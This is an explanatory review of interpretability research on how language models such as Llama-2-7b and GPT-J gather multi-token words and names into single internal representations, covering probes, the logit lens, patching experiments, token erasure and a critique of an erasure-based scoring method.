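# Whether language models represent multi-token words, names and phrases as single units

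## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary and can be a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Developers set the vocabulary before training, usually with byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small pieces of text and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample. Frequent words become single tokens, while rarer words and most names and set phrases take several. Models nonetheless handle "New York City" much as if it were one word. The question is whether a model internally forms one vector for the whole name, and whether it then writes the name's tokens one after another from that vector.

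### Why the pieces do not carry the meaning

Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, splits "northeastern" into _n, ort, he and astern (the underscore marks a space), none of which is "north" or "east". *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and others. "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without. "Patrolling" is split into pat and rolling, which are both words but have meanings unrelated to patrolling. A space before a word can also change how it is split. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that "Ralph" is often a single token in the middle of a sentence but becomes "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark.

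The tokens "pat" and "rolling" don't suggest the meaning of "patrolling", so a model needs some kind of store that links groups of tokens to meanings. Feucht and colleagues call this store an implicit vocabulary and suppose that it covers words like "northeastern", names like "Neil Young" and idioms like "break a leg". These are all multi-token units, which have one meaning but take several tokens to write. Models also cope with splits that they seldom met in training. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that when researchers fed models single characters instead of the usual tokens, they could recover between 51.1 and 96.8 per cent of the usual tokens from the models' internal vectors, depending on the model and the dataset. Those tokens were already in the models' token vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether models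 also form a single representation for a unit that has no token of its own.

Linguists have long had a similar dispute about people. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *Everyone Was Right* that there is little doubt that speakers store idioms in some form, because an idiom's meaning can't be worked out from its parts, but that it is less clear whether they store regular phrases. Usage-based theories hold that speakers store a frequent phrase whole even when its meaning is fully predictable. The meaning of "New York City" is only partly predictable, since "City" has its usual meaning but "New" does not, so meaning alone does not settle whether a speaker or a model has a separate entry for the phrase.

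### From prompt to output

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that this report uses throughout. GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, continues the text "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New", then "York", then "City".

To get there, the model first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector, in GPT-J a list of 4,096 numbers. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The feed-forward part works on each position separately; researchers often describe it as a memory, which detects a pattern in the vector and adds whatever training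 has associated with that pattern. Both parts add to the vector and do not replace it. If $x^l$ stands for the hidden states that enter layer $l$, then, leaving out some normalisation,

$$x^{l+1} = x^l + \text{attention}(x^l) + \text{feedforward}\big(x^l + \text{attention}(x^l)\big).$$

The output step comes last. The model multiplies the hidden state at the last position by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the model turns the scores into probabilities. In the simplest setting, it appends the most probable token, here "New", to the text and runs again on the longer text, where "New" has its own position and hidden states.

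Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so when a model reads "New York City", the hidden states at "New" can contain a guess about what follows but no information from it. The last-token position, at "City", is the first where the model has seen the whole unit. Feucht and colleagues give the example of the Space Needle in Seattle. At "Space", the text could just as well be about *Space Jam* or a space station. They allow exceptions, since a model that has read "The", "E" and "iff" may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

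Earlier hidden states also stay available, so at the position of "New" the model's attention heads can still use information from the position of "in". But attention in each layer can use only what the layer below has produced, so something that first arises at "in" in layer 20 can reach the position of "New" only from layer 21 upwards. Within this limit, a vector formed before "New" could influence "York".

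### Probes, lenses and interventions

Most of the evidence comes from four methods. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by how much each can show about causes, and those differences are important for this question.

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains to read some piece of information from a model's hidden states without changing the model. A researcher could train one to predict the token after next. If it predicted "York" from the hidden state at "in", that state would contain information about "York", but the model might not use it. Zhang and colleagues therefore rate the causal strength of probing as weak.

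The logit lens applies the model's own output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to find the vocabulary token that the state most resembles. It needs no training, but it assumes that middle layers encode information in roughly the same format as the last one, which is not always true. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens systematically favours some tokens over others and works poorly on several models, including BLOOM and OPT-125M. A worse problem for multi-token units is that the lens can only return single tokens, and there is no token for "New York City". Even if a model had a good vector for the city, the lens would still show "New" or "NYC" or something unrelated. To get around this, *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski, 2025) introduces an extension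 that generates whole names from a hidden state.

Patching and ablation are interventions. In patching, a researcher copies a hidden state or a component's output from one run of the model into another and observes what changes. For example, a researcher can replace the final hidden state of "Tell me something about" with the hidden state at "in" from the Madison Square Garden prompt, taken from the same layer, and see whether the model outputs "New York City". In ablation, the researcher sets a component's contribution to zero or to an average and measures what the model can no longer do.

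These give the strongest evidence of the four, with two cautions. An inserted vector can put the model into a condition that never arises in ordinary use, making part of the effect an artefact. And as Chang and Bergen (2025) point out in *Bigram Subnetworks*, a component can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary, because another component does the same job. An ablation may therefore have no effect even when the ablated component can produce the behaviour.

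### Three claims

The idea that a model treats "New York City" as one unit contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The gathering claim is that when a model reads a multi-token unit, it combines the tokens into a single hidden state that represents the whole unit, normally at the last-token position. Researchers call this process detokenization, and the resulting state is a whole-phrase vector.

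The regeneration claim is that a model given only this vector, without the text it came from, can write out all the unit's tokens in order. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes a test of this kind, in which the model has to repeat a word from the hidden state at the word's last token.

The writing claim is that a model represents a unit before it has output any part of it. At "in", for example, the model would already form a vector for New York City and then produce "York" and "City" from it. This is the claim that bears on whether models plan what they write, and evidence for it is the hardest to obtain.

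Some of these claims could be true while others are false. The vector at "City" might hold everything the model has learned about the place, including its size, boroughs and baseball teams, but not the spelling. Gathering would then be true and regeneration false. Regeneration could also succeed without any representation of the city as one thing. A vector with 4,096 numbers has room for a list, so the hidden state at "City" could keep a record of the last three tokens, which the model could then recite. Finally, both claims about reading could be true of a model that writes every name piece by piece.

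### Carried forward or recomputed

That last possibility is the main alternative to the writing claim. According to the writing claim, the model forms a vector for the whole phrase before it outputs "New", and "York" comes from that vector. In the alternative account, the model runs again on the text that now ends in "located in New" and predicts "York" from that text, without having formed a vector for the whole name at any earlier point.

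Recomputation needs only simple mechanisms, and researchers have found them in real models. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, examined very small models and described a path from a token's initial vector to the output step that bypasses every layer. This path can only predict the next token from the current one, and it often handles pairs that follow no general rule, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Chang and Bergen looked for the same function in larger models by searching for the smallest set of parameters that, with all others set to zero, reproduces predictions from the current token alone. About ten million parameters were enough, whatever the model's size. In Pythia 1B, a research model with a billion parameters, a subnetwork with 0.17 per cent of the parameters (not counting the token embeddings) gave predictions that correlated at 0.959 with simple word-pair statistics.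 Removing such subnetworks badly damaged the models.

Word-pair statistics cannot fully explain a model's predictions. The predictions of the complete Pythia 1B correlate with those statistics at only 0.632, and "New" by itself could lead to Zealand, Orleans or Jersey. Earlier text can supply the missing information. In models with a single attention layer, Elhage and colleagues found heads that combine the current token with one further back. When "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", such a model raises the probability of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". At the token "R", some heads attend back to an earlier "Ralph" and predict "alph". In the same way, a model could attend from "New" to "Madison Square Garden" and predict "York".

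These small models also make mistakes with set phrases. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because it handles the link from "keep" to the preposition separately from the link from "keep" to the ending. A model can therefore complete set phrases, usually correctly, without representing them as units. Deeper models are not limited to this method, so the absence of such mistakes in a modern model would not show that it has whole-phrase vectors.

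### Why fluent output does not decide the matter

A model could predict "New" from Madison Square Garden without already representing New York. The training loss at that position depends only on the next token, so a direct association between Madison Square Garden and "New" could do just as well. The model could then work out "York" at the next step.

In general, correctly completed names can't show whether a model carries a name forward or recomputes it. Let $c$ be the text up to "in" and $w$ the token "New". A model that carries the name forward forms a vector $v(c)$ and then computes the next token as some function $g(v(c), w)$. A model that recomputes the name uses some function $f(c, w)$. Since $v$ depends only on $c$, there is always an $f$ that gives exactly the same result as $g$. A model that recomputes names can therefore produce any text that a model carrying them forward can,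 with the same probabilities.

Houghton and colleagues raise the same concern about learners in general, that a system that stores only individual examples can make predictions that look as if it had learned abstractions. They also trained small networks on artificial languages in which a word and its grammatical class each affected what came next, but the combination of the two had no additional effect. Networks with non-linear units still developed a representation specific to the combination. It was small, but detectable in 45 per cent of runs, where chance would give about 5 per cent. The experiments tested words in classes, not phrases, and the networks were tiny, but the results suggest that a network can represent a combination that its output doesn't need. The predictability of "York" after "New" therefore doesn't show that a model lacks a representation of the whole name.

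The evidence has to come from inside the model, and a successful probe isn't enough to establish the writing claim. A probe may be able to read "York" from the hidden state at "in" even if the model later works it out afresh from "New". The patching experiment with "Tell me something about" is also ambiguous if the model writes "New" before "York", because it might then predict "York" just because the two words often occur together. A sharper test would keep "New" fixed, replace the hidden state at "in" with one from a sentence about New Orleans, and check whether the model then writes "Orleans" instead of "York". A failure to switch would be hard to interpret, because the attention heads could still attend to "Madison Square Garden" earlier in the sentence. A switch would be good evidence that the hidden state at "in" matters for the second token.

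### Why reading is not evidence about writing

The gathering claim does not support the writing claim, because a model with a vector for New York City may not use it to write the name. When the model reads "City" in someone else's text, it already has all three tokens and only has to combine them. At "in", before any of those tokens has appeared, it would have to retrieve the whole name from what it has learned about a sports arena.

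Reading and writing tokens also seem to happen in different parts of the model. Feucht and colleagues cite earlier work that found early-layer neurons that respond to the last token of a word or name, and late-layer neurons that help turn internal representations back into tokens. Elhage and colleagues add that the matrix for the output step is not simply the reverse of the one that turns tokens into vectors, so a format that suits reading may not suit writing.

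In the running example, a true gathering claim could even support the rival. "Madison Square Garden" is itself a multi-token unit. Suppose the model gathers it into one vector at "Garden", and this vector encodes the arena's location. A head at "New" can then attend to "Garden" and get the information needed to recompute "York". The model would be using a whole-phrase vector, but one that represents the arena rather than "New York".

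Once the model has written all three tokens, it processes them like any other text. A vector for the whole phrase "New York City" may well appear at "City" as a result, so finding one there does not show what the model represented at "in".

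## How the tokens of a phrase are gathered into one vector

The idea that a model gathers a phrase into one vector at its last-token position grew out of work on individual neurons, the units of a feed-forward layer that each respond to some pattern in the hidden state. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, trace the term detokenization to a team that in 2022 found neurons responding to the two-token word "Libertarian" in the early layers of its own model. A year later, other researchers found many early neurons that respond to compounds such as "social security". Most of these neurons also respond to many unrelated phrases, so no single neuron identifies "social security", but the summed response of three of them separated it almost perfectly from other combinations of tokens. This suggests how a model might recognise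 far more phrases than it has neurons.

Research on factual recall pointed to the same position. Meng and colleagues (2022) and Geva and colleagues (2023) found that feed-forward layers enrich the tokens of a named entity with information about it, especially at the last token. The company name "Beats Music", for example, is made of two ordinary words. A model's early layers build a representation of the company, and the hidden state at "Music" can then hold facts that neither word suggests. This subject enrichment shows that the model has recognised the combination, but not that it could write the name out again.

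Most of this work studied particular neurons or names in factual statements. *From Tokens to Words*, by Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, tested thousands of ordinary words, mainly in Llama-2-7b. It proposed that attention first brings information from a word's earlier tokens to its last-token position, and that feed-forward layers then add a representation of the whole word.

### Telling words from nonwords

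Kaplan and colleagues first asked whether a model's hidden states differ between real words and strings of tokens that don't form words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens between words. Each token kept its place, so the "ing" of "directing" could only become the end of a nonword. Otherwise, a probe could have told nonwords from real words just by detecting a prefix at the end of a string.

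The probe was a nearest-neighbour classifier. It labelled each hidden state based on the four closest states whose labels were known. At the last-token position its accuracy was close to chance in the first layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89 per cent in layer 13. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed the same pattern.

A model might register only that certain tokens often occur together, not that they form a word. To check this, the researchers repeated the test at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens. The first tokens of a real word also often occur together, so a probe that relied on common sequences should have done well there too, but the researchers' probe reached only 61 per cent.

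This makes the simplest version of that explanation unlikely, but familiarity could still play a part. The beginning of a word often fits several words, and the last token adds evidence that the whole sequence is familiar. The probe's mistakes are also consistent with a role for familiarity. It classified the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword, and "nonwith" and "quadruropic" as words. Even a perfect score would show only that the hidden state indicates whether a sequence is a word, not which word it is.

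### Finding the original word after a split

To test whether a hidden state encodes a particular word, researchers need something to compare it with. Kaplan and colleagues took words that are normally single tokens and split them artificially. "Cats", for example, can be split into "ca" and "ts". If the model puts the pieces back together, its hidden state at "ts" should resemble the vector for the token "cats".

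They split words from Wikipedia articles into two to five pieces and put the preceding 100 tokens of the article in front. They then applied a version of the logit lens that compares hidden states with the model's input embeddings, because they wanted to identify the word the model had just read, not the word it would write next. They counted a test as a success only if the original word was the closest match in the vocabulary.

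The success rate rose after about layer 4 and reached more than 80 per cent around layer 15. It then fell, possibly because the position begins to represent the next token instead. At least one layer gave the right answer for 93.2 per cent of the words. Rates were only slightly lower without the preceding text, so context alone does not explain the results.

Misspellings made the task harder. With a letter missing, "development" becomes "develoment", which the tokenizer splits into de, vel and oment. The hidden state at the last piece matched the correctly spelled word in about 40 per cent of cases at the best single layer, and in 66 per cent at at least one layer. A table of exact token sequences and their meanings would contain few of these misspellings, so the model must use a method that tolerates spelling errors.

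Like the experiments with single characters, both tests are limited to words that have their own token. The model learned a vector for "cats" from the many texts in which "cats" was one token, so success shows only that it can recover that vector from unusual input. For words without their own token, such as "patrolling", Kaplan and colleagues tested regeneration instead.

### Attention brings the pieces together

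To see how information reaches the last token, Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words that occur naturally in Wikipedia text. They compared how strongly the second token attends to the first with how strongly single-token words attend to the token before them. They needed this baseline because early layers attend strongly to nearby tokens in any case.

In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the second token of a two-token word attended significantly more to the first token than single-token words did to their neighbours. From layer 3 to layer 17 it attended less, and its attention to the first token fell by up to 90 per cent, as would happen if the second token's position already held the information it needed from the first. But attention weights show only how strongly a head attends to a token, not whether the model uses the information from that token.

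Kamoda and colleagues looked for the same tendency without running a model on any text. They examined the first attention layer of GPT-2, an older and smaller model from OpenAI. At the start, GPT-2 represents the token at position $i$ as the sum of a vector $e_i$ for the token and a vector $p_i$ for its position. Leaving out some scaling, the score that decides how much position $i$ attends to an earlier position $j$ in one head is

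$$s_{ij} = (e_i + p_i)\,W\,(e_j + p_j)^\top + b\,(e_j + p_j)^\top,$$

where $W$ and $b$ are fixed after training. Multiplied out, this gives six terms. One of them, $e_i W e_j^\top$, depends only on the two tokens, so a researcher can calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary.

In one head, "sap" scores highest for "iens" out of 50,257 tokens, making "sapiens", and "Al" comes second, making "Aliens". For "Jackson", the same head gives high scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". Its scores identified pairs that are common in web text well, with an average AUROC of 0.88 (a measure of ranking on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Two of the other terms favour nearby positions. A head that attends to tokens that are both nearby and likely partners is well suited to collecting the pieces of a word, and the "Jackson" example suggests that the same mechanism works for names.

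Patching shows more directly that the information matters. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, also split single-token words, but arranged them in pairs. Llama-2-7b recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", but recovers "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last token is the same in both, so any difference at that position must come from the first token, through attention. They copied the output of one attention layer at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run and let the model continue.

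They measured the result near the end of the model, as the cosine similarity between the hidden state at "or" and the state the model has when it reads "poor" as one token. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they are the same. If $s_{\text{error}}$ is the similarity in the unpatched "error" run, $s_{\text{poor}}$ that in the "poor" run and $s_{\text{patched}}$ that after patching, the effect is

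$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{error}}}{s_{\text{poor}} - s_{\text{error}}}.$$

Across 6,409 such pairs, patching the attention output of layer 1 (counting from zero) closed 53 per cent of the gap. No other single component in any layer had as large an effect. To check whether early attention strongly influences any adjacent tokens, not just pieces of the same word, the researchers ran a comparable test on ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", which need no reassembly. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these sequences, against 50.8 per cent for split words on the same measure.

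Words with more tokens need a few more layers. The last-token position had enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The middle tokens help pass information to the last one. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-token word at layer 2 reduced similarity at the last position by 21 per cent, even though the tokens at those positions had not changed.

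### What the feed-forward layers add

Attention alone does not produce the word. Busigin and Pinter showed this with a second set of pairs that share their first token. The model recovers "folder" well from "fo" and "lder", but "food" poorly from "fo" and "od". Attention's output is almost the same in both runs, and patching it closed only 1 per cent of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output in the same layer closed 53 per cent. The three attention heads that contribute most also write vectors that barely resemble the word's own vector, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.053.

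Kaplan and colleagues had reached a similar view by applying the logit lens to what the feed-forward layers add, rather than to the hidden state as a whole. With misspelled words, the original word showed up in these additions a few layers before it showed up in the hidden state. For about 70 per cent of the words, at least one addition matched. (The introduction to *From Tokens to Words* gives 85 per cent.)

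They then removed the matching additions to see whether the word would still appear. They used words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split them before the ending, so "eating" became "eat" and "ing". The ending alone does not identify the word, so the model has to combine the two parts. Removing the additions that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5 per cent of layers, reduced successful retrieval from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of additions at random had little or no effect, so the drop was not just the result of damaging the model.

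This is somewhat circular, because the researchers chose the additions that pointed most clearly to the word and then measured how clearly the hidden state pointed to it. A large drop is roughly what one would expect, whether or not the rest of the model depends on those additions.

The capital-city test avoids the problem because it measures what the model does with the word. Kaplan and colleagues gave the model the sentence "The capital of [country] is", splitting country names that are normally one token into two. Llama-2-7b got 95 per cent right with the names intact and 88 per cent with the names split. Removing random additions lowered accuracy on the split names to 74 per cent, probably because feed-forward layers also help recall the capital. Removing the additions that matched the country's name lowered it to 41 per cent.

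The 33-point difference between the last two figures is the study's best evidence that the model uses the word it has put together, but the difference could partly have other causes. The random additions matched the chosen ones in number, but not necessarily in depth or strength. An addition that points to "France" may also contain facts about France, so part of the loss could come from missing knowledge about the country rather than a failure to recognise its name.

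Researchers disagree about how the feed-forward layers do this. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieval from a loose inner lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and more than one layer may store it. Busigin and Pinter argue against discrete retrieval. They multiplied the feed-forward output of layer 1 by factors from 0 to 4, and the similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95 as the factor went from 0 to 1, then declined at higher factors. They reason that there should be a threshold if the layer retrieved words. This does not seem decisive, because the multiplication comes after any retrieval would have taken place, and adding half of a retrieved vector would probably also produce a partial effect. A lexicon as loose as the one Kaplan and colleagues describe would also be hard to distinguish from gradual composition.

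The two studies also report different timings, but they measure different things. Busigin and Pinter use patching to find the point at which the last-token position has enough information for later layers to do the rest. They place most of the gathering in layers 0 to 3, and removing any single later feed-forward output made almost no difference in their tests. Kaplan and colleagues use the logit lens to find the point at which the hidden state looks most like the word's input vector. That point can come much later, and they find the word most easily around layer 15.

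A model can also fail to gather a word's tokens into one vector. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted continuations such as "technology", much as it would for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had started a new word. For the fifth of their words that the model recovered best, its most likely next token was the same as for the intact word in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent for the fifth it recovered worst.

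### Newer models and other languages

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families. The number of layers varied with how a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with rotary encoding, in which attention uses the distance between two tokens, needed one to five layers to close 80 per cent of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. The researchers suggest that these models first have to identify the previous token, but they have not tested this. The models they tested are small by current standards, with hidden states of at most 4,096 numbers. The results cover only English words that have their own token, so they don't show whether names and rare words go through the same process.

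Some model families seem to need little processing to combine two pieces. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the vector of a whole word with the sum of its pieces' vectors. In Aya and Gemma 2, the sum corresponds to the whole word, up to a linear transformation, even when the model has read each piece separately. In Llama models, this holds only when the model has read both pieces in the same context. The account based on Llama-2-7b, in which attention has to connect the pieces first, may therefore not apply to every family in the same form.

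*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* tests two interventions on newer models reading text split into single characters. When the researchers blocked attention between the characters of the same word in the first five layers, the models recovered fewer words, which is consistent with an early role for attention. The researchers also subtracted from the hidden states at a word's characters the component that pointed towards that word. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell sharply if they began subtracting in the early layers, but hardly at all if they began later.

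The study counts a word as recovered if it is among the five closest matches at any position in the text, a looser standard than the one Kaplan and colleagues used. Recovery is also a poor guide to how much accuracy different models lose when they have to read single characters. On one set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 53.8 per cent of the tokens and lost only 2.3 percentage points, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 69.9 per cent and lost 35.8 points. The researchers report that recovery in the early layers goes together with robustness within a model family, but they could not explain the differences between families. Qwen may be using the characters in some way that this measure doesn't detect.

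There is less evidence on languages other than English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and traced which internal features contributed to particular predictions. Their tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in all five languages, but it still often broke Arabic words into small fragments. The first layers, up to layer 3, then mostly worked on reassembling these fragments. After further training on a single language, early layers did more of this assembly. The evidence comes mainly from individual examples, so it doesn't show how often the process succeeds in Arabic, but it places the process in the early layers, as the English studies do.

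## What the last token stops encoding

Feucht and colleagues found that both tokens of "Star Wars" become much harder to read from the hidden state at "Wars" within roughly the first ten layers. They had expected that state, where the model gathers the name into one vector, to still hold a record of the two tokens. They call the loss token erasure and interpret it as a sign of a process that turns groups of tokens into units.

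### Reading nearby tokens from a hidden state

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, which have 32 layers each. A probe takes the hidden state at one position and predicts the token at a fixed offset from it. The offsets ran from −3 to +1, where 0 is the current token and −1 is the one before it. Given the hidden state at "Wars" in "Star Wars", a probe with offset −1 should predict "Star". The researchers trained a separate probe for each combination of layer and offset, all on the same 428,000 tokens of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

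The main test used CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". The researchers kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 5,063 for Llama-2-7b and 5,495 for Llama-3-8b. Each model had therefore stored some information about almost every name in its test.

In both models, accuracy for the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of these names, but not at the other tokens in the prompts. The researchers found the same contrast for multi-token words such as "intermittent" and for names in Wikipedia articles, so the short prompts are not the cause.

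Feucht and colleagues report in an appendix that accuracy also drops at the earlier tokens of a name, though by less than at the last token. On ordinary Pile text, accuracy for current and previous tokens declines gradually through the layers. Token erasure therefore means an unusually early and steep drop in accuracy.

Single-token names are an exception, because the probes recovered the token before them almost every time. That token lies outside the name, so the model does not seem to discard all information about neighbouring tokens whenever a name ends. This evidence is weaker than the high recovery rate suggests, because the word before a name in such prompts is often "of" or "in", which a probe can predict from very little information.

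The drop could also occur because the probes' training data contained too few names. Feucht and colleagues give two reasons to doubt this. First, if the probes were bad at recognising the tokens in names, accuracy should also fall steeply at the first and middle tokens, but it falls less there. Second, sequences from names were about as rare in the training text as other test sequences, with a median count of zero for both. The first reason is somewhat weakened because accuracy still falls at the earlier tokens, but the second holds.

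### A score for erasure

To find units without a list of words and names, the researchers turned this pattern into a score. For a sequence that begins at position $p$ and ends at position $q$, with $n = q - p + 1$ tokens, the score is

$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q} \big[\,w(t,-1)\,\delta(t,-1) + w(t,-2)\,\delta(t,-2)\,\big]}{1+2n}.$$

Here $t$ is a position in the sequence. The second number in each $\delta$ and $w$ is an offset $i$, so $t+i$ is the position of the token to recover. The drop $\delta$ compares two layers:

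$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}\big(t+i \mid h_t^{(1)}\big) - P_i^{(9)}\big(t+i \mid h_t^{(9)}\big).$$

The vector $h_t^{(1)}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer 1, counting from zero, and $P_i^{(1)}$ is the probability that the probe for that layer and offset assigns to the correct token. The terms for layer 9 are defined the same way. A positive $\delta$ means the token has become harder to recover.

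The weight $w(t,i)$ is +1 if the token to recover belongs to the sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. Losing tokens inside the sequence therefore raises the score, and losing earlier tokens lowers it. The term $\delta(q,0)$ raises the score when the last token becomes hard to recover from its own position. Dividing by $1+2n$, the number of terms, adjusts for length.

The negative weight is meant to stop fragments from scoring well. Llama-2-7b splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If "Cal" becomes hard to recover at "g", the fragment "g", "ary" loses points because "Cal" lies outside it.

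Take the two-token name "Star Wars" in "the movie Star Wars". All the probabilities in this example are invented.

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | Wars | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.70 | +1 | 0.70 |
| Wars | Star | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | +1 | 0.70 |
| Wars | movie | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Star | movie | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −1 | 0.05 |
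| Star | the | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.10 |

The contributions add up to 1.30, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.26. Most of the score comes from the first two rows, as intended. The fourth row also adds a little, because "movie" became slightly easier to recover at "Star".

### Reading out an implicit vocabulary

The segmentation algorithm scores every possible sequence of tokens in a document and sorts them from highest to lowest. It then goes down the list, accepting each sequence that doesn't overlap with one it has already accepted, until the accepted sequences cover the whole document. Some of these sequences are single tokens.

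The algorithm can miss a whole word because it has already accepted part of it. In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, Llama-2-7b splits "percussive" into "per", "cuss" and "ive". In examples that Feucht and colleagues published with their code, "cuss" alone scores 0.398. Once the algorithm accepts "cuss", it can no longer accept "percussive".

To read out a model's implicit vocabulary, the researchers segmented 500 documents and averaged the scores of every multi-token sequence that appeared more than once. On Wikipedia text, this produced 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "North Dakota", "Czech Republic" and "Mediterranean", but also fragments such as "enn State".

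Feucht and colleagues report that 44.9 per cent of these sequences are multi-token words (30.6 per cent) or names (14.3 per cent). The true share may be lower, because the total is a simple sum and a name such as "Kuwait" could count in both groups. For Pile text they report 29.68 per cent, although their separate figures of 29.6 and 8.0 per cent add up to 37.6. They don't report how many words and names random segmentation would produce, so all these shares are hard to judge.

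The method found less than 2 per cent of the multi-token words and names in the texts. This recall is low partly because the list leaves out anything the algorithm picked only once. Feucht (2024)'s released code also reads only the first 256 tokens of each document, which would lower recall further if the comparison used whole articles. Even so, the method finds some plausible units but misses nearly all the rest.

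For Llama-3-8b, only about 5 per cent of the sequences from Wikipedia and 3 per cent of those from the Pile were words or names. Recall was 0.1 per cent or less. The sequences included "gold medalists", "by per capita income" and many chunks of code. The researchers point out that Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so more words have their own token. They think its implicit vocabulary therefore consists of longer expressions.

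The probes may also be part of the problem. The Llama-3-8b probes were trained on 428,000 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has about 128,000 entries, so each entry appeared only about three times on average, compared with about thirteen for Llama-2-7b. Since common tokens make up most of any text, the probes must have seen many entries once or never. A probe that can't recognise a token will give it a low probability at both layers, so the score will show no drop even if the model stops encoding the token.

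### Why the highest scores are hard to interpret

The score for a two-token sequence has five terms, two for tokens inside the sequence and three for tokens before it. If the probabilities of both inside tokens fall from 1 to 0 and nothing changes outside, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. The score can be higher only if tokens outside the sequence become easier to recover between layers 1 and 9.

Yet the top Llama-2-7b sequences from the Pile include "storm", which has two tokens and a score of 0.716. Multiplying that score by five gives a total of 3.58. The inside terms can contribute at most 2, so at least 1.58, or 44 per cent of the total, would have to come from tokens before "storm".

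However, the listed length of "storm" may be wrong. In the same list, "ninth" has three tokens, but the Monk passage splits it into two, "nin" and "th", so the counts may include a marker that the tokenizer adds to the start of a text. The code also omits missing terms at the beginning of a document, which raises the maximum there.

Two words from the middle of the Monk passage avoid both problems. "Dramatic" consists of two tokens, "dram" and "atic", and scores 0.582, for a total of 2.91. At least 0.91 of that total comes from outside tokens. "Using" is a single token and could score at most one third if nothing outside it changed, but it scores 0.357.

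A high score can therefore mean that a sequence's hidden states lose information about its own tokens, gain information about the text before it, or both. A two-token sequence with complete erasure and no change outside scores 0.4. Another two-token sequence with half as much erasure, a drop of 0.5 for each inside term, scores higher, at 0.56, if each of the three outside terms gains 0.6.

The maximum score from erasure alone also rises with length, to 0.57 for three tokens and 0.67 for four, so scores for sequences of different lengths are not directly comparable. Nine of the ten highest-scoring entries from the Pile appeared only twice, and the other, "storm", appeared four times. Averages over so few examples are a poor guide to the exact ranking.

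The entries at the top of the list are therefore not necessarily the ones with the strongest erasure. Reporting the inside and outside terms separately would solve most of this problem. The basic finding doesn't depend on the score, because it comes from probe accuracy on known names and words.

### Replacement, re-encoding and familiarity

Feucht and colleagues suggest that a model overwrites "Star" and "Wars" as it represents the film. The drop roughly coincides with subject enrichment at the same position, which fits their suggestion. It would also fit an account in which feed-forward layers retrieve the whole word. But the researchers probed only for tokens and did not test whether a representation of the film becomes stronger as the tokens fade.

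A token can also become hard to read without being overwritten. Each layer adds to the hidden state, so a layer could remove "Star" only by adding something that cancels it. A layer could instead add so much other information that "Star" becomes a small part of the hidden state. The probe's accuracy would fall in both cases.

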